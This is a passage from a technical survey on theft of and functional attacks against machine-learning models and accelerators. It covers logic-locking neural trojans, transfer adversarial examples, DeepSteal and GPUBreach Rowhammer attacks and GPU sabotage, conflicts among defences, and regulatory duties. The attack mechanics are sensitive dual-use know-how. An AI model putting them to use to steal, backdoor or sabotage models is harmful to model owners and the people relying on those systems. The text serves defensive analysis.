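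*Exploiting Logic Locking for a Neural Trojan Attack on Machine Learning Accelerators* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes how a dishonest factory could exploit logic locking. The factory makes extra chips and searches for a wrong key that causes errors mainly on one class of input, such as pictures of a particular person. In the largest test, the chosen key lowered accuracy by 74% for the target class and by 1.7% on average for other inputs. The factory needs the locked design and a working chip for comparison, but no training data.

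As with a hardware trojan, comparing the weights with the developer's copy would not reveal the attack. But the factory can't train the model to respond to a new trigger such as the yellow square, so it has to target a class the model already recognises. An owner who tests the chip's accuracy on each class separately would therefore probably notice the attack.

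## How theft and functional attacks feed each other

A factory can make a chip misbehave by using a wrong locking key as a backdoor, even though the locking was meant to prevent theft. Many other attacks also combine stealing a model with making it misbehave. An attacker can use a stolen copy to work out how to mislead the original, and can use bit flips to reveal a model's weights as well as corrupt them.

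### Planning an attack on a copy

An attacker who doesn't have a model's weights can use the gradient of a copy to make an adversarial image, then try it on the original. If the image also fools the original, researchers say the attack transfers.

Suppose an attacker has made a rough copy of the alarm from its answers:

original: z = 2x₁ + 3x₂ − 1

copy: z = 1.7x₁ + 3.2x₂ − 0.9

When both readings are 0.3, both models report a person. The one-step formula uses only the signs of the gradient, which are the same for both models, so the attacker lowers both readings by 0.12. The copy's z falls to −0.02 and the original's to −0.1, and both now report an empty room.

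A copy of a larger model can get many signs wrong and still be useful. In the earlier example of a photograph with 150,528 colour values, changing each by 1/255 moved z by 5.9. If the copy has a share q of the signs right, and its mistakes are unrelated to the sizes of the weights, each wrong sign cancels a right one:

change in z = (2q − 1) × 5.9

With 60% of the signs right, z moves by only 1.2. The attacker can raise this back to 5.9 by changing each colour value by 5/255, which is still a small change.

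A copy trained on the original's answers is much less useful for choosing bits to flip. Searching the copy for harmful bits gives positions in memory, such as the top bit of the 40,000th weight, but the original holds an unrelated number at that position. The attacker needs the original's actual weights, or a public model that the developer has changed very little.

### Transfer rates since 2016

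In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) attacked models on commercial services this way, seeing only the labels. For Amazon's and Google's services, they started with 100 images of handwritten digits, had the target label them and trained a substitute on the results. They then altered each image in the direction that most affected the substitute's score for its label, and had the target label the new images too. Each round doubled the collection, which reached 800 images after three rounds.

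Amazon's model mislabelled 96.19% of the adversarial examples made using the substitute model, Google's mislabelled 88.94%, and one on a third service, MetaMind, mislabelled 84.24%. The attack also evaded defences that made adversarial examples harder to compute on the target, because the substitute didn't have those defences.

An attacker can often skip the queries and use a public model as the substitute. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared many such attacks on 1,000 photographs, changing each colour value by at most 16/255. They made the examples on a ResNet-50 and tried them on other models. The table shows how often each model gave a wrong label:

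| Model attacked | One step | Ten plain steps | GRA, a stronger method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 itself | 49.2% | 99.6% | 97.5% |
| VGG-16 | 54.6% | 36.5% | 84.6% |
| Inception-v3 | 32.8% | 17.7% | 81.9% |
| ViT, a vision transformer | 11.9% | 7.5% | 46.3% |
| An adversarially trained model | 40.0% | 39.7% | 49.7% |

Taking ten steps instead of one doubles the success rate on ResNet-50 but lowers it on the other models, because the extra steps exploit details specific to ResNet-50. GRA also uses the gradients at nearby images, which makes the attack depend less on those details.

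The adversarially trained model is more robust than it looks in the table, because these rates include photographs that a model would misclassify without an attack. Its rate is about 40% even under attacks that barely transfer, so GRA may have added only about ten percentage points. The limit of 16/255 is also four times the one used in the ImageNet robustness tests described earlier.

Transfer rates vary with the models and the task. In tests on medical images, *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) found that attacks on unknown convolutional networks succeeded 75.5% of the time with the smallest changes and 79.0% with changes 16 times as large. Vision transformers were easier to fool, at 91.1% to 93.4%. In the ResNet-50 experiment, however, ViT was the hardest standard model to fool. Combining the gradients of several models almost eliminated the advantage of knowing the target's weights.

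### Reading weights through Rowhammer

An attacker who shares a machine with the model can improve a copy by stealing some of the weights. In *DeepSteal* (Rakin, Chowdhuryy and colleagues, 2021), the attacker does this with Rowhammer but flips bits only in their own memory. A weak memory cell is most likely to flip if the cells directly above and below it hold the opposite bit. The attacker stores a 0 in a weak cell, gets the victim's data into the neighbouring rows and activates those rows repeatedly. If the 0 becomes a 1, the victim's bits were probably 1; otherwise they were probably 0.

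An earlier attack, RAMBleed, used this effect to read cryptographic keys. Rakin and colleagues adapted it to collect weights in bulk. In about ten days, they recovered the top bit of around 90% of the 11 million weights in a ResNet-18. A 17-day version recovered all eight bits of 55% to 63% of the weights.

Knowing only some of a weight's bits still helps an attacker because it narrows the possible values. The top bit of an 8-bit weight shows whether it is negative, and if the top three bits are all 0, the weight lies between 0 and 31. The attacker trains a copy of the network on a small set of images, with a penalty that pulls each weight towards the middle of the range its known bits allow.

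The team used 4,096 images, about 8% of the training data, and then made adversarial examples on the copy. These are the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| What the attacker knows | Copy's accuracy | Copy's fidelity | Victim's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture only | 72.68% | 73.59% | 62.58% |
| Some top bits, after 3.9 days | 77.0% | 78.24% | 54.8% |
| More top bits, after 7.8 days | 85.39% | 86.97% | 12.49% |
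| About 90% of top bits, after 10.4 days | 88.65% | 90.6% | 2.21% |
| Everything | 93.16% | 100% | 0% |

Between the fourth and eighth days, fidelity rose by nine percentage points, while the victim's accuracy under attack fell by 42 points. The extra days would help a thief planning an attack much more than one who wanted a product to sell.

The first row makes the theft look more valuable than it is, because the copy in that row learned from only 4,096 images. In the paper's comparison, an existing attack that made its examples on a different network, Inception-V1, reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy to 20.47% without any stolen weights. DeepSteal was also less effective on larger pictures of traffic signs, where it reduced accuracy to 43.5%, while an attacker who knew everything about the network reduced it to 4.32%.

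DeepSteal requires the attacker to know the model's architecture and run a program on the same machine, and its tests used older DDR3 memory. It doesn't change the victim's weights, so neither a checksum nor an authentication tag on them would reveal the attack. Memory encryption would make the attack useless, because the attacker would recover bits of the ciphertext instead of the weights.

### Comparing faulty and correct outputs

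The MIT survey mentions another kind of theft, in which the attacker corrupts the model and works out weights from the change in its output. Suppose a neuron computes 5x₁ + 2x₂ and the attacker sets x₁ to 1 and x₂ to 0, so the output is 5. Flipping the bit worth 4 in the first weight lowers the output to 1, so that bit was 1. Flipping the bit worth 2 instead raises the output to 7, so that bit was 0. Repeating this for all eight bits reveals the whole weight, including its sign.

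For the security camera, this would take 200 million precisely aimed faults. The attacker would also have to undo each flip before making the next, and would need to see numerical outputs, not just labels. The attack is more practical if most of the weights are public and only a small added part is secret.

An integrity check can make this kind of theft easier. For example, an attacker with a laser might force a chosen bit to 0 inside a chip that halts whenever a check detects a change. The chip halts if the bit was 1, but keeps running if it was already 0 because nothing changed. The attacker therefore learns the bit without seeing any output. Cryptographers call this a safe-error attack. The check still prevents wrong answers, but designers also have to keep an attacker from learning which fault triggered it.

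### Access to a whole GPU's memory

Attackers can also use bit flips to bypass the rules that separate one program's memory from another's. A GPU's page tables record where each program's data is in physical memory. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) used Rowhammer to corrupt an entry in the attacking program's own page table. The program, which needed no special privileges, could then rewrite the table and reach all of the GPU's memory.

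Lin and colleagues demonstrated the attack on an RTX A6000 with GDDR6 memory. It requires that ECC be off and that the GPU use unified memory, which lets it share addresses with the host processor. They found two cloud providers that rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default.

They first used this access to steal a language model of about 7 billion weights running on the same card. Copying its 16 GB of weights took about a minute and a half, or roughly 180 MB a second, whereas DeepSteal had collected about 11 top bits a second.

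The team used the copied data to calculate simple statistics for each layer, such as the average weight and the share of zeros, and compared them with those of four public model families. They did not rebuild a working model. Every fine-tuned model scored at least 0.97 against its own family, where 1 is a perfect match. Some models also scored 0.94 against a wrong family, so the method might make mistakes with more families to choose from. An attacker who knows the family knows which public model to use for planning a transfer attack.

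The same access also let the team make models fail. GPU programs rely on cuBLAS, Nvidia's library of matrix routines, whose code sits in GPU memory while a model runs. The researchers disabled one branch in that code, an instruction that decides which code runs next. All five image classifiers they tested dropped from accuracies between 57% and 80% to about 0.1%, the level of random guessing. Running times changed by less than 7%, so the owner would not notice a slowdown.

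The attack left the weights unchanged, so hashing them would not reveal it. The attacker also didn't need to know the weights, because the team found the branch by experimenting on their own copy of the library, which took less than two hours. Keeping a model secret therefore doesn't protect it against an attack on the public software that runs it.

In comments accompanying the paper, the reviewers considered the access more important than the attack on accuracy, since anyone who can read and write all of the memory can both steal a model and sabotage it. They also noted that the team had shown the complete attack on only one type of GPU. *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier, 2026) reports that two other teams independently gained control of host computers through GPU bit flips in spring 2026, with the IOMMU off. GPUBreach gained the same control with the IOMMU on.

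ECC blocks GPUBreach as published, though the later GPUThor attack overwhelmed ECC on the same card. Lin and colleagues recommend keeping page tables away from users' data in memory and protecting the tables with authentication tags. Either measure would prevent both the theft and the sabotage.

### Defences that get in each other's way

Owners usually need protection against both kinds of attack, but a defence against one can weaken protection against the other. Khaled, Nicolescu and Gohring de Magalhães (2022), in *Careful What You Wish For*, tested whether adversarial training makes a model easier to copy. They trained classifiers on pictures of house numbers, one in the ordinary way and eight with different kinds of adversarial training. They then copied each by querying it with unrelated photographs:

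| Queries | Accuracy of copy, ordinary model | Accuracy of copies, adversarially trained models |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 57.17% | 59.36–65.39% |
| 25,000 | 71.65% | 72.08–78.12% |
| 50,000 | 84.29% | 84.07–86.76% |

The advantage is largest when the thief makes few queries and nearly disappears at 50,000. The copies were also about as robust to adversarial examples as the original models, so the thief gets some of the benefit of the owner's expensive training.

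Adversarial training can also conflict with methods of proving ownership. *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models* (Szyller and Asokan, 2022) combines it with three such methods. The first is a watermark made of secret inputs with odd labels. The second, radioactive data, adds faint patterns to training images so that their owner can tell whether someone has trained a model on them. The third, dataset inference, is a fingerprint that checks whether a suspect model treats the owner's training images differently from other images.

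On CIFAR-10, adversarial training alone gave a robust accuracy of 82%. The table shows what happened when the team added each method:

| Method | Ownership evidence without adversarial training | Ownership evidence with it | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | 97% of secret inputs recognised | 97% | 65% |
| Radioactive data | signal of 0.202 | 0.003 | 81% |
| Dataset inference | chance of coincidence below 10⁻³⁰ | below 10⁻³⁰ | unchanged |

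The watermark survived but reduced the model's robustness by 17 percentage points. Szyller and Asokan suspect that the oddly labelled inputs create small regions of wrong answers close to ordinary images, within easy reach of an attack. With radioactive data, the model stayed robust but the evidence of ownership disappeared, because adversarial training alters every training image and so removes the contrast between marked and unmarked ones.

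The 82% is suspiciously high for a small network. It exceeds the leaderboard record of 75.28% even though the test attack could make larger changes, so that attack was almost certainly weaker than the leaderboard's. The drop from 82% to 65% is more informative than either figure alone.

Weaker settings did not resolve the conflicts. Training on the secret inputs separately, without adversarial changes, raised robust accuracy only from 65% to 69% and reduced recognition of the watermark to 90%. Dataset inference avoids the conflict because it doesn't alter the model, but it can mistake an independently trained model for a stolen one when its training data is similar to the original model's.

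*Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) gives a rule for predicting such problems. Two defences conflict if one relies on a weakness that the other removes, or if the later one overwrites the earlier one's changes. For example, a backdoor-based watermark may not survive a defence against backdoors. The rule achieved a balanced accuracy of 86% on 30 previously untested combinations, a measure that gives equal weight to predicting conflicts and predicting compatibility.

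Adversarial training is compatible with a watermark that the service adds to its answers. The service deliberately gives wrong labels for 0.2% of queries, and a substitute trained on the answers learns these mistakes. On pictures of clothing, robust accuracy was 76.59% with adversarial training alone and 80.43% with both defences, and the watermark appeared in every copy. On photographs of faces, robust accuracy rose from 37.38% to 42.00%, and recognition of the watermark rose from 78.10% to 80.95%.

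This watermark avoids the conflict because it changes the answers without changing the weights. For the same reason, it doesn't mark a copy that a thief reads out of memory. It also gives honest users some wrong answers. At ten images a second, it would make the security camera mislabel 1,728 images a day.

Researchers have tested only a small share of the possible combinations. *Amulet* (2025), which describes a software library for running such tests, notes that there is still no comprehensive evaluation of how defences affect other risks. The experiments described here covered small image classifiers, so results for language models could differ.

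### Halting on every error

Hardware defences can conflict too, because a check that prevents wrong answers may make it easier to stop the service. Suppose the camera restarts whenever an authentication tag doesn't match. If it runs for an average time U before an attacker causes the next error, and needs a time T to recover, then

share of time lost = T / (U + T)

If an error occurs after every ten seconds of running and a restart takes 30 seconds, the camera is down 75% of the time. If it could reload only the damaged block from flash in a millisecond, it would be down about 0.01% of the time. The check detects the same errors in both cases, so the loss of service depends almost entirely on how the camera recovers.

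Fast recovery isn't possible if the attacker has also changed the copy in flash, because reloading it brings the error back. The maker then has to choose between running a suspect model and running none. A security camera that stops helps a burglar as much as one that reports "empty", unless the alarm system sends someone when the camera goes silent. For a less critical task, such as counting visitors to a shop, occasional wrong labels may be better than long interruptions.

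### When protection against one attack helps against the other

Preventing theft makes a functional attack harder if the attacker needs the exact weights. Encrypting the camera's flash and DRAM would keep an attacker from working out which bits of its 8-bit model to flip, and random flips do such a model little harm. The same encryption would help a 16-bit floating-point model less, because an attacker could use GPUHammer to ruin one without knowing its weights.

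Secrecy is a weaker defence against adversarial examples. It hides the model's exact gradients, but an attacker can instead use gradients from a public model or from a substitute trained on the model's outputs. Papernot's team needed 800 queries to train a substitute, and the camera labels that many images in 80 seconds, so a query limit would hardly help.

*PubDef* (2023) assumes that keeping a model secret will not stop attacks transferred from public models. It describes these as the most feasible attacks that ordinary system security can't prevent, and proposes a defence aimed specifically at them. This narrow focus is meant to keep accuracy on ordinary images almost unchanged, but a thief who obtains the model's weights can mount a different kind of attack, which the defence does not target.

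Preventing a hardware fault stops both the theft and the functional attacks that depend on it. Memory that counts row activations and refreshes threatened rows before their bits flip would block DeepSteal and GPUBreach, because neither works without bit flips. Detecting altered weights is not enough to prevent theft, since DeepSteal steals weights without altering them and GPUBreach can do the same.

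## Who is responsible for which protection

Only a memory manufacturer can build counters for row activations into its chips, and only the company running a service can limit its customers' queries. A model's owner therefore depends on other companies for some protections, and needs to know which threats each defence addresses before paying for it.

### Threats and defences

In the table, fault checks include ECC, checksums, and glitch sensors. Model hardening includes adversarial training, training to tolerate bit flips, and searches for backdoors. Service limits include query limits, account monitoring, and less detailed outputs. "Prevents" means the defence stops the attack if its design is sound. "Raises cost" means a determined attacker can still succeed, and a dash means the defence does nothing.

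| Threat | Encrypted memory with tags | Enclave and attestation | Masking and shuffling | Fault checks | Model locking | Model hardening | Service limits | Chip inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query extraction | – | – | – | – | – | – | raises cost | – |
| Memory readout | prevents | raises cost | – | – | raises cost | – | – | – |
| Side channels | – | – | raises cost | – | raises cost | – | – | – |
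| Misleading inputs | – | – | – | – | – | raises cost | – | – |
| Trained backdoors | – | – | – | – | – | detects | – | – |
| Bit flips | detects | – | – | detects | – | raises cost | – | – |
| Circuit trojans | – | – | – | detects | – | – | – | detects |
| Unauthorised use | prevents | raises cost | – | – | raises cost | – | detects | – |

Encrypted memory detects bit flips only because of its integrity tags, and it prevents unauthorised use only if each chip has its own key. Enclaves make memory readout harder but don't rule it out, since researchers have defeated several with equipment costing under $1,000.

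Attestation doesn't protect against bit flips because it measures software only when the machine starts. It can't reveal a circuit trojan either, because the altered chip has a genuine factory key and its signed report covers the firmware but not the circuits.

Locking doesn't hinder query extraction, because a licensed chip gives the attacker correct answers. It helps against side channels only if the lock still applies while the chip calculates. Otherwise the attacker measures the unlocked weights.

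Fault checks catch a trojan that corrupts a calculation they cover, but not one that replaces the final label. Lee and colleagues describe two further checks. In one, a spare arithmetic unit repeats the work of each regular unit in turn, and a difference between the two results reveals a fault. In the other, the chip must prove to a verifier that its outputs are correct. A trojan that changes an output has a negligible chance of passing this second check, but one that only leaks data can pass. The proofs also add overhead to the chip.

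### Dividing the duties

The chip maker provides the protections that have to be built into the circuits. The machine operator controls the building, the firmware and settings such as ECC. The model developer controls the training data and the weights, and the service operator decides who gets answers and how detailed they are. One company can have several of these roles.

Operators and developers share responsibility with the chip maker for limiting the harm from flipped bits, though news coverage sometimes gives the chip maker too much of it. Osborne (2026) writes in *AI's hidden attack surface* that no prompt filter or software patch can fix the flaw that lets one flipped bit ruin a model on a GPU. That is true of the memory cells, but an operator can switch on ECC and a developer can use 8-bit weights, and either makes a single flip much less harmful.

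When a neural network runs in a camera, the camera's buyer operates the hardware and may also be the attacker, so the network's owner can't rely on the buyer to protect it. The chip maker has to build in the protections that a data centre would provide with locked doors.

| | Security camera | Phone app | Language model on rented GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Encrypted memory, a key for each chip, closed test port, glitch sensor | Enclave, secure key storage | Attestation, encrypted links, memory that resists Rowhammer |
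| Machine operator | None (may be the attacker) | None (may be the attacker) | ECC and IOMMU on, firmware updates, guarded building |
| Model developer | Encrypted and signed weights, adversarial training, backdoor search | Encrypted and signed weights, backdoor search | Encrypted weights, key release, backdoor search |
| Service operator | Response when a camera stops | Key release, withdrawal of keys from altered apps | Account monitoring, less detailed outputs, regular hashing of the weights |

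### The security camera

The camera's maker is both developer and service operator, and can choose the chip. To protect against an owner with time and tools, the maker should look for a chip that encrypts and tags its memory, masks its AES engine and has a glitch sensor.

Lee and colleagues describe a sensor that would suit this purpose. A small cipher engine on the chip repeatedly encrypts and decrypts the same value. A glitch that disturbs the accelerator will almost certainly disturb the cipher too, so the decrypted value won't match the original. In tests, the sensor detected all three million clock glitches and all 100,000 electromagnetic glitches. Like other glitch sensors, it can miss a precisely aimed laser.

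The sensor added 5.9% to the chip's area, and the three compact encryption engines tested in *SecureLoop* took about 5% of a small accelerator's logic. Together that is about 11%, although the figures come from different chips. If masking tripled the size of the engines, the total would be about 21%. In the design described earlier, masking the whole accelerator added 64%.

Speed is a greater problem. With the compact engines, ResNet18 took 2.25 times as long as without protection. If the camera normally takes 50 milliseconds to process an image, it would take 112 with protection, or about nine images a second instead of the required ten. A network that slowed down as much as MobileNetV2 would process only two images a second. The maker therefore needs a chip with faster engines, which take up more area.

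Adversarial training adds to the cost of development but not to the cost of each camera. The maker should train against printed patches as well as faint changes to every pixel. Even then, an adversarial jacket is the main remaining threat, since training can't cover every possible pattern. The owner also can't obtain the weights but can still train a substitute on the camera's labels.

### The phone application

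Suppose a company sells a phone app that assesses from a photograph whether a mole needs a doctor's attention. The company can't choose the phone's chip or add circuits to it.

The developer's first step is to encrypt the model file. On phones that support attestation, the developer can then release the key only if attestation shows that the app is unaltered. If the model builds on a public one, the developer can use TEESlice to keep the private components in the phone's enclave. Phone makers usually decide which programs may run there, so the developer may need their permission.

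Users have little reason to fool an app that checks their own skin. A more likely functional attack is a copy of the app with altered weights. A signature on the app and its model file would expose the change. The developer also has to check the training data for planted backdoors.

The total overhead of these defences on a phone can't be calculated, because they were measured mostly on servers, FPGAs and simulated chips. The remaining threat is that someone who controls their own phone can read from its memory any weights stored outside the enclave.

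Running the model on a server would remove that threat, but the developer would then have to defend against query extraction and would become responsible for patients' photographs.

### The language model on rented GPUs

For the model that summarises footage, the camera's maker should rent whole GPUs, so that no other customer can carry out a Rowhammer attack on their memory. The cloud provider switches on ECC and the IOMMU. The maker releases the decryption key only to attested machines in a data centre it trusts, and hashes the weights regularly.

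The measured losses, 3% to 10% for ECC and 1.5% to 3% for confidential computing with tuned software, multiply:

best case: 0.97 × 0.985 = 0.955

worst case: 0.90 × 0.97 = 0.873

The maker would need 105 to 115 GPUs to do the work of 100. With standard software, which lost 35% to 39% of performance on a single B200, it would need 159 to 182. Tuning the software therefore saves far more GPUs than leaving out ECC. These totals are rough, because the ECC figures come from an A6000, which doesn't support confidential computing, and ECC may slow newer GPUs less.

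Fully homomorphic encryption would remove the need to trust the provider's hardware, because the GPU would calculate with encrypted data and return an encrypted answer. However, each calculation adds noise, and Lee and colleagues report that removing this noise can take from seconds to minutes and up to 95% of the running time. This is too slow for a service that has to answer quickly.

The main remaining threat is distillation by paying customers. Another is a dishonest provider with an interposer, but the maker can reduce this risk through audits and its choice of provider.

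### Theft and misbehaviour in official guidance

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) cover both theft and misbehaviour in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks. They list query limits, detection of suspicious queries and architectures that resist side channels as defences against extraction, but warn that well-resourced attackers can get round all of these.

The taxonomy leaves attacks on the platform running a model to ordinary cybersecurity. That is a reasonable scope for the taxonomy, but a developer who followed nothing else could miss memory encryption, attestation and ECC. The taxonomy also doesn't assign the defences to particular companies.

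NIST is working on guidance closer to a list of duties. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* will adapt NIST's general catalogue of security controls to AI systems, including their weights and settings. The name changed in October 2026, after an executive order required US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST (2026) plans separate volumes for organisations that use AI and those that develop it.

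Article 15 of the EU's AI Act mainly concerns misbehaviour in "high-risk" systems, such as those used in employment or medical devices. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, these systems should withstand errors and faults, and their makers should take measures against poisoned data and models, adversarial examples and breaches of confidentiality. Theft of a model could count as such a breach, but the article doesn't mention encrypted memory, enclaves or any other specific hardware defence.

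The article requires an "appropriate" level of robustness without giving a number. The most robust ImageNet model on RobustBench mislabels 38% of attacked images, and a maker can't tell from the article whether that is good enough. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal problems and shortcomings in these rules and in those for general-purpose models.

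The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models deals with theft in much more detail. Companies that sign it commit to protecting their most advanced models against unauthorised release, access and theft. Its appendix calls for encryption with at least 256-bit security and storing the keys in a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip. It also lists confidential computing with attested enclaves "as appropriate". Companies may substitute other measures that achieve the same aims.

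Another measure in the appendix is to limit how fast data can leave the system. At 10 kilobytes a second, the 16 GB of weights stolen in the GPUBreach experiment would take 18.5 days to copy instead of a minute and a half. Text is so compact that the same connection could still carry about 2,500 tokens a second. A busy service would need a higher limit, which would also let a thief copy the weights faster.

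Under the code, companies should guard against misbehaviour by checking training data for tampering and making their safeguards withstand attempts to bypass them. The code's security appendix doesn't mention Rowhammer, ECC or power measurements.

The code also exempts a model from the security commitment if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Code of Practice Explorer*. This makes more sense for theft than for misbehaviour. Stealing such a model gives a criminal little new ability, but the exemption also removes the check for tampered training data, and a backdoor in a weaker model can still harm the people who rely on it.

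*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, covers only theft. It defines five security levels by the attackers that each should withstand, from amateurs at level 1 to the highest-priority operations of the most capable states at level 5. Because the levels cover only theft, a company could reach a high one and still run a model with a trained backdoor. RAND recommends confidential computing and, for level 5, also proposes physical limits on bandwidth and special hardware that holds the weights and releases only answers. The report has since gained a practical use because companies that sign the EU code tell the EU's AI Office how far their security follows guidance of this kind.

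The duties in the EU code and Article 15 fall mainly on the company that supplies the model or the finished system. That company often doesn't control the hardware. Under the code, for example, developers should restrict physical access to data centres, but a developer that rents its GPUs can do this only through a contract with the GPU provider.

### Duties in force in December 2026

Article 15 doesn't apply yet. It was due to take effect for many systems in August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed it, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for products covered by Annex I, according to *Article 15* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The National Law Review lists law enforcement and critical infrastructure in the first group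 and medical devices in the second.

The duties for general-purpose models have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and enforcement is due to begin a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* that the amendment left the enforcement date unchanged. The Code of Practice is voluntary, and following it doesn't conclusively prove compliance, but the underlying legal duty is binding. The European Commission says the code's security chapter concerns only the small number of companies with the most advanced models.

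NIST's taxonomy and RAND's levels are voluntary, and NIST's overlays are still in development.

These provisions therefore currently require little from the makers in the three examples. A camera that only distinguishes people from cars is probably not high-risk, though one used as a safety component at a power station might count as high-risk from December 2027. The mole-checking app would probably count as a medical device, and its maker would have until August 2028 to comply. The language model is unlikely to be advanced enough for the general-purpose security duty to apply. None of the EU provisions discussed here obliges a chip maker to sell the camera's maker an accelerator with encrypted memory, though other laws and customers' contracts may require more.
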